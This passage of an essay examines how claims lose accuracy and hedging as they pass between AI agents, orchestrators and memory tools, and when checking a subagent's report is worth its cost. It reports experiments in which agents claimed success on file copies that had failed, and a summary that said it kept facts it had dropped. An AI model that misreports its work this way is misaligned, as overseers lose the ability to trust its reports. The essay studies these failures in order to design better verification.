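Asking for evidence therefore helps only if the receiver also checks that the evidence supports the claim. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. For the plugin, the agent could have reported that the 19-millisecond start was measured with a stand-in and that it had not yet tried the real program. An orchestrator can also read the system's state directly instead of relying on the report, though this takes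 extra work.

### Whether a receiver can know what a relay doesn't

Reports often pass through several agents before they reach their final reader, and some of those agents may not understand what they pass on. Many philosophers hold the transmission view of testimony. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a hearer knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. The view draws on a comparison with memory, since nobody can remember what they never knew.

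Jennifer Lackey disagrees. In one of her examples, a creationist teacher called Stella has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them. She still tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey argues that the pupils know this even though Stella doesn't.

A defender of the transmission view could reply that Stella only passed along what the textbook's writers knew. That reply doesn't work for Lackey's other example, in which an eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that her eye drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells Fred about it. Persia had good reason to doubt her eyes, so she didn't know there was a badger. Fred has never heard about the drops and has good reason to trust Persia, so he apparently does know. If so, testimony has created knowledge that nobody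 had before.

Stella's case suggests that an agent can usefully relay a log it doesn't understand. The final recipient can learn from the log if the agent copies it exactly and would have copied a different log just as faithfully. Understanding matters more when the agent paraphrases, because it has to judge which words it can change without changing the meaning.

Persia's case is less reassuring, since Fred's belief is true only because the doctor was wrong. If the drops had affected her sight, Fred would have received the same report with no warning. An agent that relays a claim should therefore pass on any evidence against it, including evidence the agent has decided to ignore.

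Even if testimony can create knowledge, relaying a message can't create information. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies this standard result to agents that summarise their own history. Let *S* be the true state of the task, *H* the full history, and *M* a summary that depends only on *H*. Then

I(*S*; *M*) ≤ I(*S*; *H*),

where I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Stella's pupils may know more than she does about human origins, but not more than the textbook could have told them. A relay can add information only if it brings in something new, such as its own knowledge or a look at the original file.

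### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each relay reverses a yes-or-no claim with probability *e*, independently of the others. Let *a<sub>n</sub>* be the chance that the version after *n* relays matches the original. The next version matches if the current one does and the relay keeps it, or if the current one doesn't and the relay reverses it back:

*a*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *a<sub>n</sub>*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a<sub>n</sub>*)*e*.

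Starting from *a*<sub>0</sub> = 1, this gives

*a<sub>n</sub>* = ½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With five relays and *e* = 5%, the last version matches the original claim 79.5% of the time. A report passed through one relay has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, but after five relays the ratio is only about 3.9. If the original claim is right 90% of the time, the last version is right about 74% of the time.

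Two reversals cancel out, which makes the final claim slightly more likely to be right. When the claim is a number or the name of a faulty file, a second mistake will hardly ever restore the original. The claim then arrives correct only if every relay gets it right, which has a probability of 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77.4%. Cancellation makes little difference after five relays but a large one after twenty, when the claim is right 56% of the time with cancellation and 36% without it.

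Errors may also be mostly in one direction. Suppose each relay has a 5% chance of turning "a test failed" into "all tests passed" but never does the reverse. After five relays, a report of failure is still conclusive, while a report of success has a likelihood ratio of only about 4.4.

Suppose one of the five relays checks the claim against the original source and gets the right answer 98% of the time, whatever it was told. The last version is then right 81% of the time if the first relay does the check, 89% if the third does, and 98% if the last does. The end of the chain seems the best place for the check, because it can correct only the errors made before it. This assumes that the check works equally well everywhere.

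### Errors in pipelines

Experiments suggest that information gets harder to check as it passes from agent to agent. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a pipeline of four agents that answered 140 questions about companies' finances. A researcher extracted figures from official filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's output. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the researcher's output and followed them through the pipeline.

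One example gives Boeing's production costs as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the false figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the text because it is consistent. GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. Some of this drop may be harmless, because later agents can leave out a false number.

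In a further experiment, Singh and Pawar compared different placements of a program that checks figures against reference data:

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| False numbers that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without a planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their end check could only flag errors, since no later agent was there to correct them, so it could hardly have reduced the number that survived, however well it worked. Their evidence on detection supports a weaker conclusion. A similar program found 91.9% of the errors straight after they entered the pipeline and 67.1% at the end, so early checks have an advantage, but a final check that could send the report back might still have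 removed many errors.

Adding more checks of the same kind also helped less than expected. The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. If they missed errors independently, multiplying these shares predicts that 10.6% would survive, but 16.2% did. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors and all three together flagged 76.9%, so the later two found almost nothing new.

The handover checks lowered the quality score mainly because agents didn't always use the corrections. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the false figure disappeared but the next agent didn't insert the right one. The agents in these experiments ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are old models, so the rates may be different for newer ones.

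Longer chains don't always produce worse answers. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 250 chains of three agents on familiar topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. A score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and probably already knew a lot about the topic. These agents could therefore add information, whereas Singh and Pawar's later agents had no filings to consult. The score for unsupported content depends partly on how closely claims resemble a list of reference facts, so agents may also have lowered it by removing unusual but true details.

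### How a guess turns into a fact

A claim may lose its qualifications even if its main content survives. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged whether the new version expressed more or less certainty than the original. Paraphrasing a scientific finding changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases, and rewriting it as news did so in up to 75%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one radiology example, the report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation, and the new version stated it as the cause.

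The exact rates are debatable because people agree only weakly about how certain a sentence sounds, although the judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical person did. With medical sentences, the effect also grew with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used much longer chains, passing a short news article about library renovations through 100 calls to Gemini 3 Flash. Each call had to share the important parts with the next agent. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted best, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared quickly. Asking the model to write the final version for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost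 details.

Some of this loss was to be expected, because the instruction was to share the important parts. Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that texts with different levels of certainty drifted towards moderate confidence, so relaying can weaken firm claims and strengthen tentative ones. Either change harms an orchestrator, because the wording no longer reflects the strength of the evidence.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested chains of translations, found that restricting the prompt and controlling the model's randomness reduced distortion. But Belem and colleagues found that removing randomness altogether made changes in certainty more common. A setting that preserves the facts may therefore still remove the words that express uncertainty about them.

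Memory software can make the same change in one step. Products such as mem0 and LangMem extract "facts" from an agent's conversations and store them for later sessions. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave both products a tentative remark that someone called Alice had become an administrator. Both stored it as a confident statement every time, while a control system that kept the original words never did.

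This can do harm without any attacker. In one of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator but later lost that status, and the change never reached the memory software. An agent that relied on the stored fact wrongly approved 69% of access requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction appeared in the same conversation, both products updated the record and the agent approved none.

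A summary can also be wrong about its own contents. In a test described in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent had to remember ten facts. According to its summary, all ten had been kept, but the summary contained none of them. An orchestrator that reads "all requirements recorded" in a note should therefore look for the requirements themselves.

### Whether the receiver notices the wording

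A lost qualification matters only if the receiver would have taken it into account. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested a minimal change in wording. Each model read a short description of a scene and estimated how likely a statement about it was. It then received one more piece of information, introduced either as "something else you learned" or with "Someone said that", and estimated the likelihood again. For example, wet ground suggests rain, but a water festival nearby makes rain a less likely explanation.

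The next table shows how many percentage points the estimates moved, on average, in the direction human annotators expected, and what share of them moved the opposite way.

| Model | Movement if "learned" | Movement if "someone said" | Wrong way if "learned" | Wrong way if "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
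| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% | 22.1% |

The estimates from 13 of 15 combinations of model and settings moved reliably less, by 2.0 to 8.9 points, when the information was hearsay. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model. Jhang makes no claim about how far the estimates should have moved, because the annotators recorded only the expected direction.

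The size of the discount gives a rough idea of how much the models trust an anonymous speaker. If a report either conveys the truth or carries no information, GPT-6.1 Sol's movement of 19.9 points instead of 25.3 would be right for a speaker who is informative 79% of the time. For gpt-oss-120b, the figure would be about 95%. But discounting alone can't explain all the results, because it would shrink the movements but not reverse any. The models seem partly to lose track of what the information implies when it comes as a report.

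A shift of a few points may not affect a decision. Kwon gave five models a false record of Alice's clearance, worded in various ways, and had them decide on access requests. When the record stated the clearance flatly, the models wrongly approved 81% of requests, which was every request that the false clearance would have permitted. Attributing the statement to a user made almost no difference, except that Claude Haiku 4.5 approved only 47%. Tentative wording had a much larger effect. With "probably", the rate fell to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model.

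Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident a claim sounds rather than to its source. The Haiku result is an exception, and Jhang's models responded slightly to hearsay. Still, both experiments suggest that an orchestrator will treat "the subagent reports that the checkout works" much like "the checkout works", and that "the checkout probably works" is more likely to make it hesitate.

### One source that returns as several

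Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what it was based on. Without it, an agent can mistake one claim for several. Suppose a forum post about expired codes has a likelihood ratio of 4. Two subagents read the post and report its claim, and an earlier session stored the same claim as a note. If the orchestrator treats these as three independent sources, it multiplies the odds by 64 and goes from 50% to more than 98% confident. It should be only 80% confident, because all three come from the same post.

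An orchestrator can avoid counting copies of one claim as separate evidence only if each copy still names its origin. Models are unlikely to correct this mistake by themselves, since Schuster and colleagues found that repetition alone can make models prefer a less credible source. An agent may even count its own claim twice if it writes the claim in a note and later treats the note as confirmation.

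A false claim in a shared store can also keep doing damage. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that a good search system will keep retrieving it, because a false date for someone's graduation is as relevant to a question about that graduation as the true date. Filtering for relevance or recency therefore can't remove it. The paper proposes checking that the original conversation supports a claim before storing it.

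### Notes that keep their evidence

Qualifications are more likely to survive compression when they are written in labelled fields. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the same source and degree of certainty either in brackets after the claim or in labelled fields. A model then had to compress each note, along with several others, into a very small space. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the qualification in 30.3% of the notes with labelled fields and 14.4% of those with brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help.

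With Haiku and a limit of 25 words for eight notes, the outcomes were as follows:

| Outcome | Labelled fields | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Claim kept with its qualification | 44% | 21% |
| Claim kept as plain fact | 11% | 28% |
| Claim dropped | 45% | 52% |

Leaving out a claim is usually safer than keeping it as plain fact, because an agent that finds no note about the checkout may test the checkout itself. The labels worked less well when sources disagreed, because one field then had to hold two attributions.

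A label that survives may still have no effect on the reader. In the access experiments, adding an "unverified" tag to mem0's confident record reduced wrongful approvals from 72% to between 28% and 52%, so every model still made many. Telling the models to distrust the record stopped the wrongful approvals, but they then referred every request to someone else, even when the record was correct. It therefore seems best to express the doubt in the claim itself as well as in a label. In the checkout project, the note could read "Expired codes *probably* no longer crash the checkout", and then list the source (a subagent's trial of one code on one page), the version of the code and the date.

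When Kwon gave three of the models a reliable staff directory to compare with the false record, they made the right decision every time. The directory was correct by design, so the test doesn't show what would happen if both sources were out of date. A second note based on the same conversation would not have helped.

Agents also need a way to correct notes. In the case of the miscounted tasks, the agent had written the wrong total into a project status file. After the user objected, it had to correct the file and deliver the new version, because an apology alone would have left the error for the next session to read. If each note identifies the report it came from, an orchestrator that later finds the report is wrong can trace every copy of the error.

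## When checking a claim is worth its cost

An agent reading the project's notes next week may see that expired codes probably no longer crash the checkout. It can test a few codes before releasing the new version or rely on the note. Testing takes time and money, so the choice depends on how likely the note is to be wrong, how likely the test is to reveal the error, and how much harm a mistake would do.

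### A rule for checking

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is false, *c* the chance that a check catches it if it is, *L* the loss that catching it would avoid, and *k* the cost of the check. An agent that relies on the claim unchecked expects to lose *pL*. If it checks first, it pays *k* and still loses *L* whenever the claim is false and the check misses it, so its expected cost is *k* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. Checking is the cheaper option when

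*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose the claim that the checkout works has a 15% chance of being false, releasing a faulty checkout would cost 100, and a check costs 5. A check that catches 80% of false claims avoids an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.8 × 100 = 12, so it is worth doing. If the checker is a model that shares the sender's errors and catches only 30%, the check avoids an expected loss of 4.5, which is less than it costs. At these values, a check is worth doing only if it catches more than a third of false claims.

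The catch rate has to refer to mistakes this sender actually makes. A reviewer might find 80% of the bugs a developer plants in the code but only 30% of those a subagent leaves behind, because the subagent has already fixed the ones a similar model would notice.

False alarms make a check less valuable. If the check also rejects 20% of true claims, and each wrong rejection costs 30 in repeated work, the net benefit drops by 0.85 × 0.2 × 30 = 5.1, from 7 to 1.9.

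Repeating a check also soon stops being worthwhile. After one check that catches 80% of false claims, a claim that passes has only a 3.4% chance of being false. Even if the errors of a second check of the same quality were independent of the first one's, it would avoid an expected loss of 2.7, which is less than its cost.

The rule assumes that the agent would otherwise act on the claim. Suppose that releasing a working repair gains 20 and that the check never rejects a working repair. If the claim has a 30% chance of being false, releasing the repair unchecked loses 16 on average, so an orchestrator that can't check should hold it back. Checking first gains 3 on average, so an orchestrator that can check should do so. If the chance is 50%, even checking first loses 5 on average, so the orchestrator should send the work back without checking it.

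### Irreversible actions and limited budgets

If the developer can restore the old checkout within minutes, a faulty release might cost only 10. The same check then avoids an expected loss of 1.2, which is less than the 5 it costs. But suppose the agent is about to delete old customer orders because a subagent reports that a backup exists, and losing them would cost 10,000. The agent should then check before deleting them, even if there is only one chance in a thousand that the report is false, because the check avoids an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 8, which is more than 5.

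An agent can sometimes reduce the loss it would cause by acting on a false claim, instead of checking the claim. OpenAI's Model Spec recommends backups and dry runs before irreversible steps. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant offers to archive them so the user can recover any it removes by mistake.

When an orchestrator can't afford every check that would pay, it should start with those that avoid the most expected loss for each unit of cost. These figures are invented:

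| Claim | Chance it is false | Catch rate | Loss avoided if caught | Cost of check | Expected saving per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup is complete | 2% | 95% | 2,000 | 2 | 19 |
| The checkout works | 15% | 80% | 100 | 5 | 2.4 |
| The new payment library is compatible | 5% | 50% | 400 | 8 | 1.25 |
| The error message has no spelling mistakes | 30% | 90% | 2 | 1 | 0.54 |

With a budget of 7, the orchestrator should check the claims about the backup and the checkout. The spelling claim is the most likely to be false, but it is the only one that is never worth checking, whatever the budget.

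### Checks that depend less on the sender

A check usually catches more of a sender's mistakes if it relies less on what the sender did or believes. The table starts with the most independent kind of check.

| Check | Example | How it can repeat the sender's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read the system's state | Enter an expired code in the test shop | The agent may try the same code that the sender tried |
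| Run the test again | Run the project's original tests on the new code | The tests may not cover the case that fails |
| Derive the answer by another method | Calculate the discounted price from the price list and compare it with the shop's | Both methods may start from the same misreading of the discount rules |
| Ask a different model | Have another company's model review the repair | Both models may have learned the same false claim |
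| Ask the same model again | Start a fresh session with the same brief | The new session has all the misconceptions that came from training |

The order is a sensible default, but details can change it. If the subagent wrote the tests itself, calculating the price separately may be a more independent check than rerunning them. Checking with a different model is more useful if the software hides which model did the work, and less useful if the two models' errors are strongly correlated. Telling an agent to verify a claim does little if every search leads back to the same page.

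An independent check can still miss many faults. Trying one expired code, for example, tests the claim directly but catches only faults that affect that code. An orchestrator should first decide which observation would show that the claim is false, then find the way to make that observation with the least effort.

### Who decides that a task is done

An experiment in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) shows how much the choice of check matters. It used a live service that stores files at several sites, where changes take time to spread between sites. Seven models, with eight runs each, had to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program, whose results the agents never saw, checked every three seconds whether that site held the right number of bytes. The copy arrived within the 30-second deadline in 33 of the 56 runs.

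Orzechowski and colleagues then took the same recorded runs and applied several ways of deciding whether the task was done. They repeated this for runs with an added delay that made the deadline impossible to meet, and for a task in which agents had to delete a file from every site. Each figure is out of 56 runs.

| Basis for accepting the task as done | Copying: false completions accepted | Copying: true completions not accepted | Delayed copying: false completions accepted | Deletion: false completions accepted |
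|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| No failed calls or service alarms | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| A model that reads the agent's record | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One look at the files when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Agents reported success in 21 of the 23 ordinary copying runs that failed and 24 of the 33 that succeeded. The likelihood ratio of a success report was about 0.8, so the report was no evidence that the copy had arrived. A check of the files that found the copy had a ratio of 23.

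The model that read the agents' records avoided false completions mainly by accepting very little. It accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. Such a judge would be useful only where a false completion is extremely harmful and the work is easy to repeat.

In 20 of the 21 false reports of success, the agent had read something back from the service before reporting. In six, it saw nothing at the target site and reported success anyway. In five, it took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof that the copy had arrived, and in four, it mistook the total size of a folder for the size of the file. In the other five, the copy did arrive, but after the deadline. Because an agent can misinterpret the system's state even after reading it, it is safer to let ordinary code compare that state with a condition set in advance.

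The comparison is biased towards reading the state, because Orzechowski and colleagues used the same kind of reading to define success. A damaged file of the right size would have passed. One reading can also be too few. A single reading missed nine of the 16 failed deletions, perhaps because a file can disappear from view while a site still holds its data.

They also tested the separate program as a gate that released a success report only after detecting the required state. If the agent had used the wrong target, the gate called the agent again with the right one. If the service was slow, the gate waited and checked again. In 112 copying runs, half of them with the added delay, the gate accepted 109 completions and ended the other three as unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109.

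The gate was cheap. For Claude Sonnet 5, it raised model spending on ordinary copying from about $0.20 to $0.23 per task, including the cost of redoing failed work. Without the gate, three of the model's eight copying runs missed the deadline. If the gate catches every such miss, then by the checking rule it pays for itself whenever an unnoticed miss would cost more than about nine cents. This estimate rests on only eight runs and leaves out the cost of running the storage service.

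A developer can also make false claims less common by telling the agent exactly what will be checked. When Orzechowski and colleagues gave agents the target, the condition and the deadline, missed deadlines fell from 23 to 8 out of 56 runs. But the agents still reported success in six of those eight, so the check remained useful.

### Following the protocol and getting the right result

Many systems that coordinate agents check that an agent followed the agreed protocol for completing a task, but not that its output is right. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) calls the first kind of check a coordination contract and the second a verification contract. In the paper's example of a coordination contract, the software treats a task as finished if the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open, and the agent has confirmed at least twice that it is done.

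The second example is a program that accepts any report containing the text "tests: pass", even if nobody ran a test. Both examples are simplified and don't come from a particular product, but the mistake is easy to make. A developer who sees "validated" beside a subagent's report may not realise that the software checked only the report's format.

Automated tests avoid this mistake if the software runs them itself, within the limits of what the tests cover.

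Romanchuk and Bondar mainly examine what happens when agents produce changes faster than people can check them. Suppose a reviewer can study 10 changes a day and agents submit 200, all needing the reviewer's approval. The reviewer can keep up only by approving whatever passes the automated tests. The reviewer then has the authority to approve the changes but doesn't understand them, and nobody else has both the authority and the understanding. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum, and limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong. If a change that breaks checkout reaches customers, the reviewer can cite the passed tests, and the record of those tests may be based on an agent's report.

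They argue that adding automated checks makes the vacuum worse, because reviewers with limited time will read the quick results instead of the code. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. Even if they are right, the shop may still be safer. If a new test catches more faulty checkouts than reviewers miss by reading less code, the shop catches more of them overall, although fewer people understand the changes.

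Romanchuk and Bondar give an organisation three options: slow the agents down, make somebody responsible for a whole batch of changes, or openly let the system decide and accept liability for the results. The second seems the most practical for a busy project. The reviewer could study ten of the 200 changes properly and use them to judge the rest, instead of glancing at all 200. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that even partial verification becomes impossible beyond a certain workload, but that holds only if someone must approve every change separately.

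### Claims without a cheap check

Some claims can't be checked easily. Suppose a subagent forecasts that the repaired checkout will raise sales by 4% next quarter. The developer has to decide on advertising now, before the sales figures can show whether the forecast was right. Asking several models for forecasts adds little if they share the same optimistic bias. The orchestrator can check the past sales figures and the arithmetic, but the forecast could still be wrong even if both are correct.

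Judgements of research quality are also hard to check because there may never be a clear result to compare them with. If a subagent reports that a study of discount pricing is sound, an orchestrator can confirm that the cited papers exist and that the code reproduces the published numbers. It is harder to confirm that the study asked a sensible question or chose a fair comparison group. Experts can assess this, but their time is expensive and they may disagree.

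Marchal and colleagues suggest that when nobody can check an agent's conclusions directly, evaluators should check its process instead, including whether the reasoning is consistent and the conclusion testable. This can expose bad work, but a consistent argument can still start from a false assumption, so process checks may catch few of the mistakes that matter most.

The orchestrator can still reduce the possible loss. It could release the new checkout to 5% of customers and compare their purchases with everyone else's before the developer pays for advertising. If a trial isn't possible, it should give the forecast less weight and tell the developer that the decision depends on it. It should also save the forecast with its date, so that it can later compare the forecast with actual sales and update the subagent's track record.

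### What written norms leave to judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, but neither document contains a formula for when to check a claim. OpenAI's Model Spec is most specific about instructions that arrive in tool results. A model should ignore instructions that are clearly irrelevant to the task and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If the user may have intended an instruction but it could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the uncertainty prominently in its answer.

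OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 clarification that lets relevant tool outputs carry implicit authority when that fits what the user wants. For example, a coding agent may follow a project's instruction file. The Model Spec says that such a file in the current folder deserves more trust than a text file in the user's downloads, and that a random web page deserves none. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 update mentions false or unsupported premises, but no change to the rules on tool outputs.

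Under these rules, a model should consider how trustworthy a tool is, but they don't explain how to estimate this or how much weight to give the risk of a false factual claim. The rules on delegation have a similar gap. An agent must make sure that its subagents stay within the limits the user agreed to and stop when told to. This restricts the damage they can do but doesn't ensure that their reports are true.

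Anthropic's constitution deliberately leaves more to judgement, which it generally prefers to strict rules because rules fail to anticipate every situation. It accepts that rules make more sense when errors are severe, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. All three reasons apply to deleting customer orders on a subagent's word, so a developer could reasonably require a check there and let the agent decide whether to check claims about spelling. The constitution also warns that excessive caution has downsides, which is a reason not to verify everything.

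Marchal and colleagues ask more of the sender. They want agents to demonstrate competence in a subject, through expert-supervised tests and deliberate attempts to make them fail, before anyone deploys them widely in it. They also want tests of how well an agent judges other agents' trustworthiness. They want claims to be falsifiable, which means an agent should be able to list its evidence, the tools it used and how it weighed conflicting sources, and say what would make its conclusion wrong. For example, a subagent could report that its repair fails if the payment library returns an empty expiry date, so that the orchestrator can test that case.

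Such an explanation is still testimony, though. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that models' written reasoning often doesn't reflect how they reached an answer, and that a long explanation can make people trust a system too much. They also propose having a third agent settle conflicts between two trustworthy ones by examining both logs. This leaves open when a conflict justifies the extra work, and how to choose a third agent that won't make the same mistake as one of the first two.

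None of these documents proves how agents behave. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, Anthropic says something similar about Claude, and the framework from Marchal and colleagues is a proposal. A developer still has to measure the error rates and choose the thresholds.

### Spot checks and escalation

Constant checking can destroy the benefit of delegation. If a subagent saves the orchestrator 10 units of work per job and each check takes 5, checking every job uses up half the saving. If the only reliable check is to redo the job, checking every job removes the whole saving. OpenAI's Model Spec makes a related point about people, that asking users to confirm every step is often impractical and too many trivial requests may teach them to approve everything automatically.

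Spot checks avoid most of this cost. If the orchestrator checks a random tenth of the jobs, the average cost falls to 0.5 per job. Suppose the subagent makes false claims in 15% of jobs and a check catches 80% of them. Ten checks then have a 72% chance of catching at least one false claim, and 20 checks have a 92% chance.

Spot checks mainly give the orchestrator an estimate of the subagent's reliability to use in the checking rule. After 19 checks in a row find no errors, the same uniform prior used for track records gives a 1/21 chance, or 4.8%, that the next check finds one. With a possible loss of 100, that next check would avoid an expected loss of just under 5, so it would no longer be worth its cost as protection for that job. The orchestrator should still check a few jobs at random, because a new model version or a harder kind of task could make the old results misleading.

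Spot checks don't protect against rare disasters, since checking a tenth of the jobs leaves nine tenths unchecked. The orchestrator should check every time before an action that is irreversible or could do serious damage. For the remaining jobs, it can run a quick check on each one and a thorough check only when the quick one finds something suspicious.

Suppose a cheap check costs 0.5, flags 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 15% of claims are false, it flags 17.5% of all claims. Running the thorough check on only those brings the average cost to about 1.4 per claim, compared with 5 for checking everything. Escalation catches 48% of the false claims if the two checks' errors are independent, and the thorough check alone catches 80%. The better policy depends on what a mistake would cost:

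| Loss from a false claim | Net benefit of checking everything | Net benefit of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 500 | 55.0 | 34.6 |

With these figures, checking everything becomes the better policy once a mistake costs more than about 76. Escalation depends heavily on the cheap check, because a false claim that it misses never reaches the thorough one. A search for the words "tests: pass" would be a poor first check because it would flag almost nothing. A short program that enters one expired code in the test shop would be better, and it could run after every repair.
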